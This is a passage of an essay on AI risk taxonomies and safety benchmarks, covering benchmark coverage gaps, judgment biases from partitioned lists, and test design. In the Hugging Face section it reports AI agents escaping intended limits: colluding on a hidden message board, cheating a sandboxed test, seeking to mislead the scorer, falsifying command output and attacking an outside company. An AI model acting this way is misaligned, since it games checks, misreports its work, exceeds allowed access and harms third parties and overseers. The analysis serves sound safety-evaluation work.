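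Biologists sometimes narrow a wastebasket taxon instead of dissolving it. They kept the dinosaur group Carnosauria, for example, by studying its members closely and tightening its membership criteria. Taxonomists of AI risk could likewise narrow an overly broad category such as "misuse" by stating what belongs in it and moving everything else out.

### What 210 benchmarks test

The 2026 review also estimates how much safety testing is limited to risks that people have already identified. The researchers coded each benchmark by hand for whether people are aware of the risk it tests and whether they understand that risk, meaning they have evidence of how the failure happens. The answers give four classes, known as the Rumsfeld matrix after the US defense secretary who made the phrase "known unknowns" famous.

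| Class | What it means | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | People know the risk and have verified how it happens | A fixed set of jailbreak prompts | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | People expect the risk but don't fully understand it | Software that searches for new jailbreaks | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | Specialists have documented the problem, but safety testers overlook it | Errors on data unlike the training data | 5 (2%) |
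| Unknown unknowns | Nobody foresaw the behavior | Herding among several interacting agents | 2 (1%) |

The researchers call their counts indicative rather than precise, which seems right because the boundaries are debatable. For example, software that searches for new jailbreaks looks for new ways to cause a familiar failure, so another coder might have put some of the 33 benchmarks in the top row.

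The 1% is also low partly by definition. Once researchers discover an unforeseen behavior and publish test items for it, it is a known risk, and the next benchmark to use those items counts among the 170. Fixed tests of known risks are also useful, because developers can repeat them on every new model and compare the results. The imbalance is a problem when a developer runs only these tests and treats a good score as a general assurance of safety. The shortage in the third row, which has five benchmarks, seems more avoidable, because the knowledge already exists in another field and someone only has to bring it over.

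The researchers' simplest recommendation is to include a statement of blind spots with every benchmark. It would list the types of risk the benchmark tests and how, the types it excludes, and any assumptions about how the model is used, such as only one message per conversation. They found explicit statements like this for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%). A developer who reads that a jailbreak test excludes manipulation over several messages knows to look for another test before releasing a chatbot.

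But the same people write the benchmark and the statement, so the statement can list only the blind spots they know about. Psychologists have found that people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out.

### Out of sight, out of mind

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published an experiment on how people judge why cars fail to start. They showed participants a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into possible causes. The full tree's six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief, such as vandalism. A seventh category covered "all other problems". The participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures fell into each category.

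Other participants saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. They were warned that the categories shown probably didn't cover every possibility. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have added the missing branches' share to "all other problems". The table is based on figures from Slovic and colleagues' 1980 account.

| Participants who saw a cut tree | Branches missing | "Other" with the full tree | "Other" with the cut tree | "Other" if they had fully adjusted |
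|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students moved only 6.2 of the 39 missing percentage points, about 16%, to "other". They gave the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a tree with branches removed also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start in general.

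The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive as the students, but by the same calculation the mechanics did clearly better, moving about 41% of the missing share. The groups were small, and only 13 other mechanics saw the full tree. Still, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they also failed to adjust completely.

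These results suggest that a safety team shouldn't rely on its own sense of whether a list is complete. If its members are like the first group of students, a team that budgets for unlisted risks by intuition will set aside less than a third of what it would have allotted to those risks had it seen them listed.

### Unpacking and equal shares

People's estimates also depend on how finely the items on the list are divided. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994) by proposing that people judge the probability of descriptions rather than of events. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" refer to the same event, but people generally judge the longer description to be more likely.

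In the theory, each description *A* has a degree of support *s*(*A*), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is:

*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*)/(*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

Unpacking a description into parts usually increases its support, because people think of cases they had not considered. Suppose "the next serious incident will be a cyberattack" has a support of 3 and "it will be something else" has 7, so the judged probability of a cyberattack is 30%. If the evaluator instead lists ransomware, data theft and attacks on power grids, each with a support of 2, the total is 6 and the probability rises to 6/13, or 46%. Unpacking "something else" would lower the probability of a cyberattack. The paper's experiments confirmed both effects. The probabilities people gave the separate parts also tended to add up to more than the probability they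 gave the whole, but the excess was smaller when they estimated frequencies. Evaluators might therefore do better to ask "How many of the next 100 serious incidents will be cyberattacks?" than "How likely is the next serious incident to be a cyberattack?"

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a different mechanism in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005). They think people start by giving every listed category an equal probability and then adjust too little toward what they believe. Five studies supported this, for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but it also affected leading experts in decision analysis. Fox and Clemen argue that forgotten causes can't fully explain the effect, so reminding people of everything on the list would not remove it.

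A simple formula illustrates the idea. If the list has *K* categories, *b* is the share that a person would otherwise give to a subject, *m* is the number of categories that the subject occupies, and *λ* is the strength of the pull toward equal shares:

judged share = *λ* × *m*/*K* + (1 − *λ*) × *b*

Suppose the members of a team believe that cyberattacks deserve 40% of a budget of 6,000 test items, and that *λ* is one half.

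| How the list is divided | Categories on cyberattacks | Judged share | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and everything else | 1 of 2 | 45% | 2,700 |
| Cyberattacks and nine other risks | 1 of 10 | 25% | 1,500 |
| Nine kinds of cyberattack and everything else | 9 of 10 | 65% | 3,900 |

The team's beliefs are the same in every row. An evaluator who gives every leaf the same number of items, roughly as AIR-Bench does, in effect sets *λ* to 1.

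People divide money in a similar way. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the grouping of options influenced how people divided money among beneficiaries, spread pleasant experiences over time and chose from menus. The influence was weaker among people with relevant experience or strong preferences. Dividing a test budget is more like these tasks than like estimating probabilities, though none of the participants were planning safety tests. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a related 2003 experiment, also supports the effect but found that it depends more on context than expected. Assuming any particular value of *λ* for a safety team would be unwise.

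The fine list may give the better estimate, as splitters could argue, because it reminds people of dangers they had overlooked. The fault-tree experiment shows that people's answers depend on the list, but it doesn't show which list gives the most accurate answers, because its "correct" figures came from other participants who saw the full tree, not from repair records. Evaluators need outside evidence to determine that, such as how often users make each kind of request and how much damage each kind of failure has done.

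Where such evidence is missing, a team can take some easy precautions. It can divide its budget among a few broad subjects according to exposure and severity, and only then split each subject into narrower categories. It can set the size of the reserve for unlisted risks before anyone sees the list. It can also ask two groups to divide the budget using different versions of the taxonomy. If one group gives cyberattacks 1,500 items and the other 3,900, the taxonomy is influencing the decision more than it should.

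### The Hugging Face break-in

A case from July 2026 is a hard test for any list of risks. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a supposedly isolated computing environment, and proved its success by retrieving a hidden code. METR and another safety organization, Redwood Research, later investigated the events of 7 to 13 July.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that one agent decided it could not solve its task legitimately and set up a message board on an internal service that other agents could reach. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they had a method that worked throughout the test, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject obvious cheating, so they spent days looking for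 ways to mislead it and disguise what they had done. About 700 of them joined an attack on an outside company, Hugging Face, most commonly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

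The table classifies the case under three of the schemes described earlier and adds a row for the European Code's longer list of possible sources of risk.

| Scheme | Closest categories | Would they have prompted a test for this? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, four specified risks | Cyber offense; loss of control | Only in part |
| EU Code, sources of systemic risk | Collusion with other AI systems; evading human oversight | Probably, if someone had combined them |
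| MIT subdomains | Cyberattacks and weapons; AI pursuing its own goals; multi-agent risks | Possibly, because of the multi-agent subdomain |
| AILuminate hazards | Nonviolent crimes, which include hacking | No |

AILuminate is the least helpful because it grades a chatbot's written answers, and an agent can break into a company's servers without writing anything objectionable to a user. No person had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had no harmful request to refuse. AILuminate's makers designed it for chatbots, so this isn't a defect, but nobody could have judged the danger from a good grade.

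The case fits easily within the four European risks. However, a provider could easily have believed that it had covered cyber offense, because the agents were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. That test was designed to measure whether agents could exploit the programs assigned to them, not what they would do if a task seemed impossible. "Loss of control" is closer to what went wrong, but the category is too broad for a test writer to know what to build.

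The Code's finer list is more useful because it names collusion and the evasion of oversight. Prandi and colleagues found no questions on either in the six benchmarks they examined in 2025. An evaluator using the list might still have tested the two separately, with two agents fixing prices and one agent switching off a monitor, but only a test that combined them would have resembled the events of July.

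MIT's scheme also has the categories this case needs, including the subdomain for multi-agent risks. But coders file each entry only under the most relevant subdomain. If they filed this case under cyberattacks, someone searching for examples of agents working together wouldn't find it.

Suitable categories are easy to find after the event. To compare the schemes more fairly, experimenters could give each one, as it stood in June 2026, to a different group of evaluators who had never heard of the case and ask them to write tests. The experimenters would then count the tests in which several agents could communicate, had a reason to cheat and could reach an outside system. A fine scheme might do better because it includes the word "collusion", or a coarse one might do better because its users felt freer to combine ideas.

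At least one list now includes this kind of behavior, China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which came out two months after the attack.

### Finding risks that nobody listed

**Open-ended red teaming** means trying to make a system misbehave without following a fixed list of questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* recommends more of it, including software that keeps altering prompts until one gets past a model's safeguards, language models that write new evaluations, and experiments with several agents at once. It also suggests websites where outsiders can submit failures and get credit for them. Each verified failure would go into the next version of the benchmark.

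These methods differ in how well they find failures that aren't on the list. Altering prompts mostly finds new routes to a failure that somebody has already defined, because the software needs a rule for recognizing success. Experiments with several agents are more likely to produce something unexpected. Neither method gives a failure rate for a category, because nobody knows what share of possible behavior the testers tried. A red team that finds nothing in a week can't tell whether the model is safe or the team didn't think of the right tests.

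OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, according to a company presentation that Greenblatt cites. Since the agents were wrong about the scorer, it would apparently have counted their cheating as success, so the scores alone would have looked good. Without any new tests, someone who regularly read a sample of the agents' records, with no checklist except "Is anything here strange?", might have found the boards before July. This depends on accurate records, and in over 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had deliberately falsified the output of a command. Those falsifications were trial runs and easy to notice, but better ones would make such reading less reliable.

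Incident reports can add risks to a scheme that its designers did not foresee. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the most serious ones for the "motives" behind them and the training that produced those motives. This would also help with classification, because the Hugging Face attack looks like a cyberattack when sorted by result but like cheating on an exam when sorted by motive. The remedies differ too, since better security would protect the next target, while changes in training might remove the motive for cheating.

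Reports are a poor guide to how common each risk is, especially if they come from the news. Slovic and colleagues describe a study of two American newspapers, which printed about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of the number of deaths closely followed the coverage. A single incident is enough to justify a new category, but the number of incidents in a category should not determine its share of the test budget. Waiting for an incident is unacceptable for risks such as an engineered pandemic.

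Reporting rules may exclude the most informative cases. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of the US Congress introduced on 23 July 2026, citing the break-in. Developers would have to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a model hiding its actions from monitors, but only if these occurred outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were taking part in a structured test when they broke in that July, so a company could argue that the bill wouldn't require it to report the incident.

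**Scenario tests that span categories** are the most direct remedy for harms that fall between them. Testing every combination is rarely feasible. The four European risks form only six pairs, but MIT's 24 subdomains form 276. A scenario involving five subdomains covers ten pairs, but covering all 276 would still take at least 29 such scenarios. Each subdomain must be paired with 23 others, four per scenario, so it must appear in at least six scenarios, and 24 × 6/5 is 28.8. Many of those scenarios would be absurd, such as one that combines unequal performance across groups, nerve agents and the welfare of AI systems. It makes more sense to build each scenario from a mechanism by which one failure could lead to another.

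For the July case, evaluators could put a group of agents in a fully simulated network, give some of them impossible tasks, leave a shared storage folder open and include a mock outside company. They would record whether the agents communicate, cheat, hide the cheating or attack the company. They should list the result as evidence under cyber offense, loss of control and multi-agent risks, and note that all three entries come from the same scenario so that nobody counts it three times.

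Such scenarios take a lot of work to build and grade, so there will be few of them. If 30 independent scenarios produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 9.5%. A small set is therefore better for showing that a failure is possible than for ruling it out. When a scenario produces a failure, evaluators can change a single element and run it again, for example by closing the shared folder or making every task solvable. If the attacks stop when the tasks are solvable, developers have a cause to work on, whichever category the attacks belong to.
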